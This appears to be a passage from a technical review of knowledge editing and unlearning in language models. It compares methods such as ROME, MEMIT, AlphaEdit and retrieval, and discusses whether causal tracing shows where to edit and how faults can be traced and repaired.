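Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026) automated the writing of such questions in *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*. They collected facts from DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia, and used a program to find rules in them, for example that spouses tend to share a citizenship. A language model then turned the rules into questions. In their running example, an edit changes the actress Valerie Hobson's citizenship from British to Australian, and the edited model is then asked for her husband's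 nationality.

Reported F1 scores, which measure how many words an answer shares with the reference, are up to 24 points lower on the consequences of edited facts than on the facts themselves. The largest gap came from fine-tuning GPT-2 large, which scored 24.6 on the edited facts and 0.45 on their consequences. ROME on GPT-2 medium scored 16.4 on the facts and 8.7 on the consequences.

This benchmark is recent, but its results are weak evidence about current models. It covers only the GPT-2 family, and no method scored above 24.6 on the edited facts themselves, so most of the edits barely worked. A method called Knowledge Neurons scored higher on the consequences of the edits (14.3) than on the edited facts (1.3). The questions may explain this. For an edit about where Carl Sagan worked, one published sample question asks for his occupation and expects "author", which a model could answer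 without any edit. An editor that hardly changes the model could do well on questions like that.

Portability scores on newer models are better evidence. In Ren and colleagues' tests, single ROME edits to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason before it answers, produced the target answer in 36% of cases and the right consequence in 18%. The figures were 43% and 8.9% for AlphaEdit, and 3% and 4.4% for the unedited model. Some of ROME's edits therefore carried through to their consequences, but few of AlphaEdit's did.

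The Hobson example raises a harder problem than low scores, though, because changing a woman's citizenship doesn't change her husband's. Spouses share a citizenship often enough for a program to find the rule, but they don't have to. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024), Hase and colleagues treat the question of what a correct edit should imply as one about how a rational believer revises beliefs. Someone who learned that Hobson was Australian might think it slightly more likely that her husband was too. They might instead suppose that she had moved, or that the old record was wrong. The edit request doesn't specify which, so a low score on such a question can reflect either bad reasoning or the absence of a conclusion that a careful person would also avoid.

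### Hundreds of edits to one model

Anyone who maintains a model this way would need to correct it repeatedly. Ren and colleagues edited Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one fact after another and tested it after 1, 10 and 100 edits and after the full ZsRE set. Most methods that change parameters, including ROME and MEND, fell to near zero on all four tests. AlphaEdit, the exception, finished with 69.49 for reliability and 55.50 for generalization, but only 8.38 for locality and 8.58 for portability.

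They also published figures for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. In the table, the first number in each cell is for single edits and the second is for sequential editing. SCR is a retrieval method.

| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Portability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 3 | 3 | 15.5 | 4.4 |
| ROME | 36 → 1 | 42 → 0 | 3 → 0 | 18.0 → 0 |
| AlphaEdit | 43 → 46 | 24 → 35 | 13.5 → 8 | 8.9 → 7.6 |
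| GRACE | 31 → 38 | 3 → 3 | 15.5 → 15.5 | 4.0 → 4.0 |
| SCR | 85 → 90 | 84 → 90 | 15.5 → 15.5 | 41.9 → 45.3 |

Editing can also damage mathematical reasoning. Ren and colleagues tested the edited reasoning model on mathematics problems. Its average accuracy fell by 2.74 points after 10 ROME edits and was close to zero after 100. MEND reduced accuracy to zero within 10 edits. AlphaEdit again did better, staying close to the unedited model's accuracy after 100 edits and occasionally exceeding it. This result fits poorly with the paper's general claim that parameter edits consistently damage core capabilities. AlphaEdit's weakness is that editing a fact doesn't update the model's answers about what follows from it.

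How edits are applied also matters. After Liu and colleagues used MEMIT to make 2,000 edits to Llama-3, the model gave the new answer for 98.2% of the Multi-CounterFact prompts. They applied the edits in 20 batches and protected earlier edits when adding new ones, an improvement borrowed from AlphaEdit. Their test was also easier, since it asked for a short continuation of a familiar prompt. Making edits one at a time, with methods that take no account of earlier ones, very often destroys a model's ability to repeat them, but a large number of edits does not do so by itself.

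Events are harder to edit than isolated facts because one event can change several facts about several people. On ELKEN, a dataset of events, Ren and colleagues found that most parameter edits did poorly even when made one at a time, and failed almost completely when made in sequence. AlphaEdit's scores also dropped sharply on ELKEN.

### A theory of fragile directions

Ren and colleagues offer a geometric explanation of why a small change to one layer could affect so much. Run *n* sample inputs through the model and collect the vectors that a layer outputs. A standard calculation, singular value decomposition, finds a set of perpendicular directions and gives each a number, *σ*, that says how much the vectors vary along it. The typical size of the activity along direction *k* is *σₖ/√n*. If an edit moves the layer's output by *cₖ* in that direction, its size relative to the normal activity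 is

*Rₖ = √n·|cₖ| / σₖ*

With 10,000 samples and *σ* = 100, normal activity has a size of 1, so a shift of 0.1 gives *R* = 0.1. With *σ* = 0.1, normal activity has a size of 0.001, so the same shift gives *R* = 100. The edit is the same size in both cases, but in the second it is 100 times the size of normal activity.

Real layers contain such weak directions. In layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest *σ* was about 4,922 and the smallest about 0.00004, a ratio of more than 100 million. Ren and colleagues found that even one edit often raised *R* above 1 in many directions. If successive edits all push the same way, *R* grows in proportion to their number.

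The argument rests on three assumptions:

1. The model's activity is spread very unevenly over the available directions, with a long tail of weak ones. Ren and colleagues call this dimensional collapse.
2. Each edit is small enough that a linear approximation describes its effect.
3. The directions themselves stay roughly fixed while the edits accumulate.

Measurements support the first assumption, although "collapse" is a strong word for it. Ren and colleagues estimate that most of the layers they list effectively use 76–80% of their 4,096 directions. Only the last layers fall much lower, to 50% and then 25%. The second assumption looks reasonable for single edits. The third holds for the strong directions early in a sequence of edits, but the weak directions, which the theory is about, drift quickly. Ren and colleagues reply that drift makes the real damage worse than their formula predicts.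 They may be right, but the formula then no longer predicts how much worse.

A large *R* also doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong answer. Later layers may not use a direction that normally has almost no activity, in which case disturbing it would do no harm. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this and say they are describing fragility, without claiming that weak directions matter for meaning. To see whether *R* is related to wrong answers, they checked whether it rises as scores fall during sequential editing. The rank correlation between *R* and reliability was −0.86 for ROME and −0.96 for MEMIT (−1 would mean a perfectly inverse order). For AlphaEdit, none of the correlations was statistically significant.

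Those correlations are weak support, because distortion can rise and accuracy can fall as edits accumulate without one causing the other. A better experiment would disturb only the weak directions of an unedited model, by as much as an edit does, and test whether its answers get worse. Ren and colleagues call their framework a falsifiable hypothesis, which seems right.

### What the locality scores mean

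Ren and colleagues define locality as giving the same answer as the unedited model. By that definition the unedited model would score 100, but the reasoning model in the table above scored only 15.5 before editing. The published score must therefore compare answers with the dataset's reference answers, many of which the unedited model never gave. So AlphaEdit's edits probably did not change more than 90% of the unrelated answers, even though its locality score was only 8.38.

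A single AlphaEdit edit lowered the reasoning model's score by 2 points from its unedited baseline of 15.5, and a long sequence of edits reduced it by about half. A single ROME edit lowered it by 12.5 points. GRACE and SCR matched the unedited model exactly. The 8.38 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also has to be compared with that model's score before editing.

The work on locality by Liu and colleagues explains why such baselines are low. They checked 2,000 ZsRE locality questions and found that only about 33% of the reference answers matched what Llama-3-8B-Instruct said. On the other two-thirds, the model had no correct answer for an edit to damage. Ren and colleagues used a different model, so the exact figure doesn't carry over to their results, but the dataset is the same.

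Another common test, by contrast, is too lenient. It checks only whether the old answer remains more probable than the new one on a neighbouring question, so a model can change a lot and still pass. Liu and colleagues propose dropping the reference answers and comparing the model with itself. Their simplest version measures how much the edit changes the model's probability distribution for the next token at the end of a question. An unedited model therefore scores as unchanged whether or not it knew the answer. The comparison still doesn't show how much change would matter to a user.

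### Retrieval as a rival

SCR beat every parameter-editing method that Ren and colleagues tested. On the reasoning model, it gave the new answer to 90% of edited questions after the full sequence of edits, and did equally well when they rephrased the questions. AlphaEdit, the best parameter-editing method, scored 46% on the original questions and 35% on the rephrased ones. SCR also did better in nearly every test on events.

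Retrieval handles long sequences of edits better because it adds each correction as text and leaves the weights unchanged. Ren and colleagues found that it made edits faster but answers slower, and that no method was fast at both. Retrieval looks like the clear choice for an operator who corrects a few facts a day and can tolerate a short delay.

Retrieval did not reliably get the model to work out what follows from an edited fact either. SCR's portability on the reasoning model was far higher than that of any weight edit, but only 45.3%. A model can have the new fact in its context and not use it in the next step of an argument.

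### Models that reason before they answer

Edits can also fail in reasoning models because the old fact can reappear in the chain of thought they write before the final answer. Ren and colleagues describe edited models that produced the correct next token but then returned to the outdated fact in their reasoning. Others invented a plausible explanation for the new answer or lost track of the question.

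In *CRANE*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied edits to models that take both images and text. They edited Vision-R1, which writes its reasoning in a marked section before answering, and counted an edit as a "grounded success" only if the answer was right and the reasoning relied on the new fact. Teacher forcing skips the reasoning section. With 200 test cases and one edit at a time, the gap between the teacher-forced score and grounded success ranged from 5.5 to 99 percentage points. The largest gap was for the editing method WISE, on images that contradicted the edit. For LLaVA-1.5, which doesn't write out its reasoning first, the gaps stayed under 23 points.

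Part of the problem was that editing often broke Vision-R1's normal reasoning format. The model never produced that format after fine-tuning, with or without a small adapter, or after editing with WISE. GRACE preserved it in 0.5% of cases, and IKE, which adds examples of edits to the prompt, preserved it in 85.5%.

But IKE had a different problem. It supplies the edited fact in the prompt, and a reasoning model may reject that fact if it contradicts the picture. In one test, the picture showed the Central Library of UNAM, a university in Mexico, and the edit said it was Brasenose College, Oxford. The model's output identified the building correctly, pointed out the contradiction and rejected the edit. With rephrased images, IKE's grounded success was 10.8% when the picture contradicted the edit, compared with 57.2% when the two were compatible.

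Huang and colleagues count this as a failure and train their own retrieval method to make the model follow the edit over the image. They report 96.9% grounded success on conflicting cases. But the building really was the UNAM library, so it was sensible for the model to follow a clear photograph over a false label. The example shows that reasoning can override an edit, which is a defect only when the edit is true.

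### The reply from ordinary chat

Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, argue that the usual tests of an edit's consequences measure the wrong thing. A typical test gives the model a phrase to complete, such as "The name of the position held by the father of Thomas Davis Lamb is", and checks the probability of the very next words, so the model has no room to work out first who the father was.

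They support this with a theoretical argument. An edit request specifies what the model should say only after one kind of prompt, so any number of different models can satisfy it perfectly and still respond differently to other prompts. Which of these models an editor ends up with depends on the method's built-in biases, such as ROME's restriction to changing a single layer. Ye and colleagues conclude from case studies of MEMIT that these biases are hard to control.

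One proposal is to rely on the model's own ability to combine facts. Suppose an edit moves the origin of the musician Spike Hughes from London to Philadelphia, and someone asks which famous food comes from his home city. The edit doesn't have to store "cheesesteaks" under his name if the model can recall that Hughes is from Philadelphia, write that down, and then use the facts it already has about the city.

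To test this, they took deliberately false edits and multi-hop questions from a benchmark called EVOKE. They made one edit at a time and sent the model each question as an ordinary user message, with default settings and no instruction to reason step by step. Another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, graded the replies from 0 to 5 for what they call factuality, and they rescaled the grades to a 100-point scale. Factuality here means consistency with the false edit, so a reply earns full marks if it clearly uses the new fact to reach its conclusion, and zero if it goes back to the old one.

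| Model | Unedited | Fine-tuning | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat | 8.4 | 33.0 | 25.2 | 49.6 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 3.4 | 17.8 | 9.6 | 55.0 | 52.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 5.0 | 16.6 | 21.6 | 64.6 | 57.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.4 | 49.6 | 43.0 | 65.8 | 60.8 |

The low scores in the unedited column show that the edits are responsible for the scores in the other columns. ROME averaged 65.8 on Qwen3.5-9B, with 56.7% of replies getting full marks and 24.2% getting zero. Ye and colleagues take this split to mean that a model either learns the new fact and applies it throughout its reply or doesn't use it at all. Among the correct replies from the edited model, 81.3% worked through the question step by step, compared with 75% for the unedited model, so the edit had not disrupted how the model usually answers. The grades also look trustworthy. On a sample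 of 100 replies, human raters gave an average factuality score of 3.17 out of 5 and the grading model gave 3.21, with a correlation of 0.88.

Their explanation is less well supported than their result. They credit the reasoning ability of stronger models, and the ROME and MEMIT scores do rise from the weakest model to the strongest. But the fine-tuning and MEND scores don't rise steadily, and a model with half a billion parameters reached 49.6 with ROME. The comparison with older tests also changes both the chat format and the scoring method, so it can't show which change made the difference.

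Even so, a current model in a normal conversation reasoned correctly from a ROME edit more than half the time. ROME dates from 2022, and many researchers had concluded that its edits could produce the target words and little else. Some of the failures in earlier work must therefore come from tests that gave models no room to reason. That can't be the whole explanation, because Ren and colleagues also let their models write freely and still recorded low portability. However, they used different questions, and their single-edit figures come from a different model. No experiment has yet put both sets of questions to the same model under the same conditions.

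The study gave each model only one edit, so it does not address the collapse under sequential editing. It also did not test negation. It does confirm that edits leak into other facts about the same subject. After ROME edits to Qwen3.5-9B, the new answer was more probable than the correct one in 67.25% of prompts about a different attribute of the subject, compared with 6.33% before editing. Given "The profession of Spike Hughes is", a model with this fault would give "Philadelphia" a higher probability than "musician". Those prompts were phrases to complete. In chat, Ye and colleagues graded only the multi-hop questions, so whether the leak is milder in conversation is unknown.

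Some of the replies they present as successes again raise the question Hase and colleagues asked. One MEMIT edit moved Wanne-Eickel Central Station from Germany to Switzerland. Asked about the country's official languages, Qwen3.5-9B correctly listed German, French, Italian and Romansh, but added that the station is in the canton of Aargau. Another edit changed the original language of *Mariana Pineda* from Spanish to Tamil, and the model described the work as a Tamil epic poem. A station in Switzerland has to be in some canton, but the edit did not specify one, and the model named Aargau as confidently as it stated everything else.

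## Does knowing where a mechanism sits show how to change it?

Locate-then-edit methods assume that finding the component that carries a fact also shows which weights to change. Experiments since 2023 only partly support this. Causal tracing, the usual way to find the component, gives almost no help in choosing which layer to edit for a particular fact. A more detailed account of how models recall facts has led to more robust edits, though so far only on narrow tasks.

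### The argument from location

The argument for locating a mechanism before editing it is that changing the mechanism responsible for an error corrects the error, while changing another part of the model can only compensate for it. Causal tracing seems to locate the mechanism, because restoring a single hidden state can bring back an answer that noise had removed. If the middle feed-forward blocks supply "Seattle" as the Space Needle's location, their weights are the ones to edit. An edit anywhere else should either fail or leave the old fact in the model, where other prompts can still retrieve it.

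If this is true, edits to a fact should work best at the layers where tracing finds the strongest effect for that fact. Meng and colleagues had compared tracing with editing only in averages over many facts, so their results could not show whether the two agree for individual facts.

### Tracing scores against edit success

Hase, Bansal and colleagues made the comparison fact by fact in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and used ROME to replace each with a false answer, editing nine of the model's 28 layers one at a time. They scored each edit by the rise in the false answer's probability as a share of the largest possible rise, so raising it from 0.2 to 0.6 would score 0.5. A layer's tracing score was the share of the true answer's lost probability that returned when they restored the feed-forward outputs of five neighbouring layers.

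At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing score and edit success was −0.13, so edits worked very slightly worse where tracing found more of the fact. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, the tracing score alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%. Tracing placed many of the facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, yet the average edit success score at layer 6 was 99%.

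ROME averaged above 96% at every layer except the last, so there was very little variation for tracing to explain. Much of the 94.7% may just reflect the poor edits at the last layer. However, Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with rephrased questions, neighbouring subjects, a second dataset, GPT-2 XL and another way of locating facts, and reached the same conclusion each time.

The researchers also changed the editing task to give tracing a better chance. In one version they erased a fact, and in another they strengthened it. In the version most similar to tracing, they trained the model to give the right answer even with noise added to the subject's name. Across these tasks and four editing methods, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in scores on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Because much of the variation remained unexplained, a ceiling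 on the scores can't account for tracing's small contribution. The evidence still comes from short English prompts and models of six billion parameters or fewer.

### Why edits work in the "wrong" layer

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can override what other layers contribute. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so a large enough addition at one layer may outweigh information that built up over five or ten others. On this view, many layers could store a given fact, and training happened to use some of them. They admit this would be surprising. Reordering a transformer's layers badly damages it, which suggests that it matters where information enters the stream.

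They also argue that tracing and editing are different problems. Tracing finds the hidden states that carry a fact while the model processes one prompt, whereas editing requires finding the weights whose change would best alter the answer. A hidden state can carry information from elsewhere, so a strong tracing effect may mark a place the fact passes through rather than where it is stored.

A few examples in *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) fit this reading. Tracing placed the knowledge of "Paris" at layer 16 for the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 for a third wording. If tracing found where the fact is stored, the layer shouldn't change with the wording. Three prompts about one fact are weak evidence, but someone editing the model who traced only one of them would have had no reason to doubt the layer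 it gave.

A successful edit also doesn't show where a mechanism sits. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) describes a search for changes to a single attention head that make a model's answers more truthful. Of 24 heads picked at random, changing any one of five worked as well as the best larger intervention. None of the five had high probing accuracy, meaning a simple classifier could not read truthfulness well from their activity. Researchers often confirm that they have found a mechanism by changing it and checking that the behaviour changes. If several unrelated heads pass this check, passing it doesn't show that any of them holds the mechanism.

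### A good layer for the model, whatever the fact

Tracing may still help to choose one layer for a whole model. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited each fact at every layer, recorded the best result, and compared it with always using the single layer that did best on average. They used R-ROME, a repaired version of ROME. On LLaMA2-7B and the ZsRE questions, the best layer for each fact gave 96.9% success and the fixed layer gave 96.7%. The gap was usually small, but on a set of biographies, GPT-2 XL scored 89.0% with the best layer for each fact and 82.6% with the fixed one. The good layers were in different parts of different models but changed little between datasets.

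Causal tracing was worse at finding them. On those biographies, the layer it selected gave only 68.9%. Datta and colleagues propose a different criterion, which needs no trial edits. For each layer, they compute the dot product of the gradients for the old and new answers. It is large where a change to the weights would strongly affect both answers in a similar direction. Layers chosen this way beat traced layers in nearly every test on GPT-2 XL, but by an average of only about 2% on a combined score. Tracing still did better than picking layers at random, so its averages contain some information about where to edit.

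How well a mechanism's location predicts where to edit depends on the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) covers models that fill in blanked-out words instead of writing strictly from left to right. In LLaDA, the average tracing effect and the success of edits had a correlation of 0.98 across layers. In Dream, the correlation was 0.33, because edits still worked well in layers where the tracing effect had declined. Two other ways of locating facts agreed with tracing in both models, so the measurements in Dream were probably sound, even though they didn't settle where to edit.

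Developers of editing methods still choose layers by tracing. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) splits its edits to GPT-J because tracing located formulas and descriptions of a rule in layers 2–4 and instances of it in layers 13–15. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) provides some support for the practice. On Gemma3, traced layers scored 75.0 on a fine-grained test of generalization, compared with 70.9 for the last three layers, but they scored lower on fine-grained locality, at 17.4 against 19.8.

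### Editing the step that looks up the fact

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, accept most of this criticism but attribute the problem to the kind of localization used. Causal tracing and related methods, which they call output tracing, rank components by their effect on the final answer. This favours components that turn a fact into an answer, even if other components supplied the fact. Suppose a model first identifies an athlete as a basketball player and later moves that information to the end of the prompt, where it becomes the word "basketball". An edit to the later step can change the word while the model still represents the athlete as a basketball player. A different kind of question might then produce the old answer without using the edited step.

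To find the earlier step, they trained probes (simple classifiers) to predict an athlete's sport from the activity after each layer. The probes' accuracy rose sharply over layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, so they treated the feed-forward blocks in those layers as the ones that look up the sport. For more varied facts, where probes were impractical, they first found the components that act directly on the answer and then the feed-forward blocks that supply them.

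Researchers fine-tuned only the chosen components, using the same number of weights for the lookup, output-tracing and random selections. In one task, they trained models to give a false sport for 16 or 64 athletes. All the selections did about equally well on the prompt used in training. But when the models answered multiple-choice questions, edits to the lookup blocks produced the new sport over 40% more often than edits placed by other methods.

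Guo and colleagues then retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. If an edit had only hidden the old facts, a little retraining on some of them might bring back the rest. Retraining restored as much as 63% of the old answers after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup blocks. Probes also found the original sport in the early layers of the models edited by output tracing, with peak accuracy close to 100%.

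Another experiment tried unlearning, which means removing knowledge without replacing it. The aim was to make the models forget that the basketball players play basketball but still know every other athlete's sport. The table shows how often the models still gave the right sport for the basketball players, and their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

| Weights trained | Original prompt | Multiple choice | MMLU |
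|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
| Chosen by attribution patching, a faster form of output tracing | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| Lookup blocks | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| All feed-forward blocks | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

Output tracing did poorly in this experiment. Attribution patching scored perfectly on the original prompt, but multiple-choice questions could still recover most of the knowledge. The advantage of the lookup blocks over training the whole model is less certain, because whole-model training had already brought the multiple-choice score below the 25% or so expected from guessing among four sports. The lookup blocks mainly lost slightly less on MMLU.

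The evidence has other limits. When the task was to reassign every player of one sport to golf, most selections of components worked about equally well. The retraining test was informative for only one task, because on the others the old answers came back either too easily or hardly at all, whichever components the edit had changed. The probe results are partly circular, since Guo and colleagues used probes to choose which layers to edit. The multiple-choice and retraining results are better evidence because they don't have that problem.

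These findings are consistent with those of Hase and colleagues, who tested whether an edit produced the new answer. Editing almost any layer can do that. Guo and colleagues tested whether the old fact was still in the model, and the result depended on which step of recall they edited. To find the right step, they had to work out the steps by hand, which they did for a narrow class of facts.

### A test with a known location

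All these experiments have to infer where a fact sits, but in *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) chose the location themselves. They continued training two OLMo models, with one and seven billion parameters, on the email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driving-licence numbers of invented people. They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. Training examples about a group could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could still change any weight.

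Boglioni and colleagues then tried to remove three of the groups with unlearning methods and checked which weights each method changed. Their score is the probability that a weight holding the target information ranks above a weight that doesn't, so 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO scored 0.515, the best of the existing methods, which included AlphaEdit and MemFlex. An "oracle" method, which was given the exact weights to change, scored 0.915. Yet SimNPO suppressed the addresses nearly as well as the oracle.

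The difference showed under an attack that tried to bring the information back by fine-tuning on other people's data. The oracle leaked the fewest email addresses, despite its very simple unlearning objective, while AlphaEdit and MemFlex leaked large portions of theirs. The pattern didn't hold for every kind of data. For phone and licence numbers, SimNPO resisted the attack as well as the oracle did, and MemFlex leaked no phone numbers from the larger model.

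Correct localization can therefore make removal more lasting, at least when the information has a definite location. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that memories in an ordinary model may be less localized. The test also puts existing methods at a disadvantage, because the planted weights are scattered at random, without the structure that a method like AlphaEdit relies on, and AlphaEdit used a layer range from earlier work without any new tracing. A score near chance means that these methods did not find the planted weights, but they might still find knowledge stored by an ordinary model.

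### One request, many possible models

Even when a mechanism has been located correctly, many different models can satisfy the same edit request. Ye and colleagues call this non-identifiability, because the request doesn't specify which of those models to produce.

The two-number layer used earlier to explain ROME shows this on a small scale. The edit has to map (1, 1) to (1, 3), and all three of these matrices do so exactly:

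| Edited matrix | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| [[1, 0], [0.4, 2.6]] | (1, 3) | (1, 0.4) | (0, 2.6) |
| [[1, 0], [0, 3]] | (1, 3) | (1, 0) | (0, 3) |
| [[1, 0], [2, 1]] | (1, 3) | (1, 2) | (0, 1) |

There is only one matrix, so the engineer knows exactly where to make the edit. The engineer must still choose among changes that all produce the requested answer but have different side effects. ROME chooses the one in the first row. In a full-sized model, even the optimizer's settings can affect the choice.

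Ye and colleagues illustrate this with MEMIT, which edits at the end of the subject's name because tracing found that position important for recall. A request to make Steve Jobs the founder of Microsoft is met equally well by a model that favours "Steve Jobs" whenever Microsoft comes up. On the three larger models they tested, MEMIT tied the new answer mostly to the subject's name, and its edits changed the model's answers about other facts concerning the subject even more often than ROME edits did. The new answer was more probable than the correct one for 70–75% of prompts about a different attribute, such as the year Microsoft was founded, compared with 2–6% before editing. For prompts about the same attribute of other subjects, such as the founder of Amazon, the figure rose from 10–16% to 18–21%.

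The finding about location was correct but not detailed enough. The designers learned from it that later layers rely on the state at the subject's name, but not how to change what that state conveys about the founder without also changing what it conveys about the date.

Their other case is a learning rate that few people had questioned. To find the new hidden state for a subject, ROME and MEMIT run gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.5, which means large steps, and then shrink the vector if it has grown too long. PMET, PRUNE and AlphaEdit inherited this setting. It reaches the target answer quickly, but Ye and colleagues found that it produces vectors far longer than a model's normal ones, even after the shrinking. With a learning rate of 0.01, the vectors looked normal.

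They compared this slower MEMIT with MEMIT-LTI, which adds three constraints to keep the edited model's recall process close to the original's. On Llama-3.1-8B, the slower MEMIT did better on every measure they used, covering both edit success and unwanted spread. The learning rate wasn't quite the only difference, because the slower MEMIT also had 100 optimization steps while the others had 25. MEMIT-LTI kept the old, higher learning rate. Its constraints might still help at a lower rate, but nobody appears to have tested this. The comparison does show that a routine setting can affect an edit's side effects more than a constraint built from a theory of recall.

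### What an engineer would need to predict

To change a component safely, an engineer needs a causal account of what it does, including what else depends on it. For the state at the end of "Microsoft", the engineer needs to know which later components use it and for which questions, and whether other layers could supply the old answer once this one stops. If they can, a multiple-choice question or a little retraining may bring the fact back.

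Such an account can be tested in a way that a tracing score can't. Before making an edit, an engineer can write down which answers should change and which shouldn't, including answers to questions unlike the edited one, and then check them. An unexpected change would reveal a dependency that the account had missed. Guo and colleagues came closest to this when they reasoned that changing the last steps of recall would leave the sport in the model's earlier layers, and then found it there. But their account covers only how a few models recall an athlete's sport and some similar facts, and nobody has an account of everything a typical feed-forward block does.

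Boglioni and colleagues suggest that developers who train on sensitive data could confine it to chosen weights or modules from the start, so they would know where it is without searching. They would still have to find out how the rest of the model depends on those weights before removing them.

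## Can a fault in behaviour be traced to its cause and repaired?

Researchers have traced some faults to particular parts of a model and repaired them there. Most of these successes involve small models, with faults that the researchers had planted or already understood. In a large August 2026 study of faults that nobody had planted, researchers made most of the repairs by retraining the model, without looking for an internal cause.

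Debugging a model takes four steps:

1. Detect the fault, by finding the kind of input on which the model misbehaves.
2. Locate its cause, by finding the internal parts that make the difference on those inputs.
3. Intervene, by removing, weakening or retraining those parts.
4. Test the repaired model on new cases, including ones unlike those that revealed the fault, and check that its other abilities survive.

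Retraining a model on examples of good behaviour skips the step of finding the fault's cause. But a repair aimed at the cause might work even when no available examples show the difference between good behaviour and bad.

### Removing components

In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) locate faults by repeatedly disabling random parts of a model. Their method, COAR (component attribution via regression), divides a network into components, such as the filters of an image classifier. It ablates a random 5% or 10% of them by setting their weights to zero, then records the margin on each picture. The margin is the score of the right class minus the highest score of any wrong class, so a positive margin means a correct answer. For ResNet-50, a classifier with 22,720 filters, Shah and colleagues repeated this 100,000 times.

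COAR then fits a linear model for each picture:

*margin ≈ b + the sum of wᵢ over the components left in place*

Suppose a network has three components, with weights of 2, −4 and 1 for some picture, and *b* is 0. The predicted margin is −1 for the whole network, which means a wrong answer, and 3 without the second component, which means a right one. But the network may need that component for other pictures. Shah and colleagues therefore take each component's average weight on the pictures they want to fix, subtract its average on a reference set, and divide the difference by its standard error. They then ablate the components with the most negative results.

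Components interact, so their effects do not necessarily add up. With 5% of ResNet-50's filters removed, the predictions of COAR's linear model had an average correlation of 0.65 with the true margins, so the model is far from exact. The best alternative, which removes one filter at a time and adds up the effects, reached only 0.34.

Unlike causal tracing, COAR predicts the effect of the same operation that makes the repair, which is ablation.

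Shah and colleagues tested it on classifiers that rely on a misleading cue. In the Waterbirds dataset, most training pictures show water birds against water and land birds against land, so a classifier can do well by looking at the background. Their classifier was right on 87% of test pictures, but on only 64% of those in the worst-performing group. Ablating 210 filters raised the worst group's accuracy to 83% without lowering average accuracy. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, ablating 26 filters raised the worst group's accuracy from 47% to 85% but lowered overall accuracy by 5%. Finding the filters took only 20 training pictures from each group, and the gains were comparable to those of specialised training methods.

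These repairs worked without an explanation of the fault. Somebody had to know which groups the model did badly on and supply labelled pictures of them. The weights don't show whether the ablated filters detected water or something that tends to appear with it. Shah and colleagues say that ablation is probably not the most effective way to edit a model, and that they used it to test whether their estimates were useful.

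In another test, the researchers added a blue square to half of the "airplane" pictures in a training set to create a backdoor, a hidden trigger that overrides the classifier's normal answer. Adding the square to test pictures cut accuracy from 89% to 37%. The researchers then used COAR on ten pairs of pictures, with and without the square, to find 25 filters whose removal raised accuracy to 84%. Accuracy on pictures without the square changed by no more than 1%. Making those pairs required knowing what the trigger looked like, which someone who suspected a backdoor in a real model would usually not know.

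### Letting a person choose what to remove

A person can't easily judge whether a filter or a neuron ought to go, because most of them respond to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders are supposed to break a model's activity into pieces that a person can judge. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a hidden state *x* as a sum:

*x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + error*

Each *vᵢ* is the direction of one feature, *fᵢ* measures how active that feature is on the current token, and *b* is the same for every token. Training penalises both the error and the total size of the *f*s, and the second penalty pushes most of them to zero on any one token. A person can then read the texts in which a feature is active and guess what it stands for.

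In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders for every layer of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as the hidden state has dimensions, but still left 1–15% of the variation unexplained.

They used the features in a repair method called SHIFT. The task was to tell from a short biography whether someone is a professor or a nurse. Marks and colleagues trained the classifier only on male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label perfectly and nothing in the data showed that profession was what mattered. They then repaired it as follows:

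1. They estimated how much each feature contributed to the classifier's accuracy, using gradients to approximate the effect of setting it to zero, and kept the 67 features with large effects.
2. They read the texts in which each of the 67 was most active, looked at the words it made more or less likely, and decided whether it had anything to do with the task. They judged 55 features irrelevant, including some that promote female-associated words in women's biographies.
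3. They set those 55 features to zero.
4. In one version, they then retrained the classifier on the original biographies.

The test used equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. All figures in the table are percentages. A gender score of 50 means the classifier's answers no longer reveal the person's gender.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
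| 55 neurons removed, chosen using the balanced test data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
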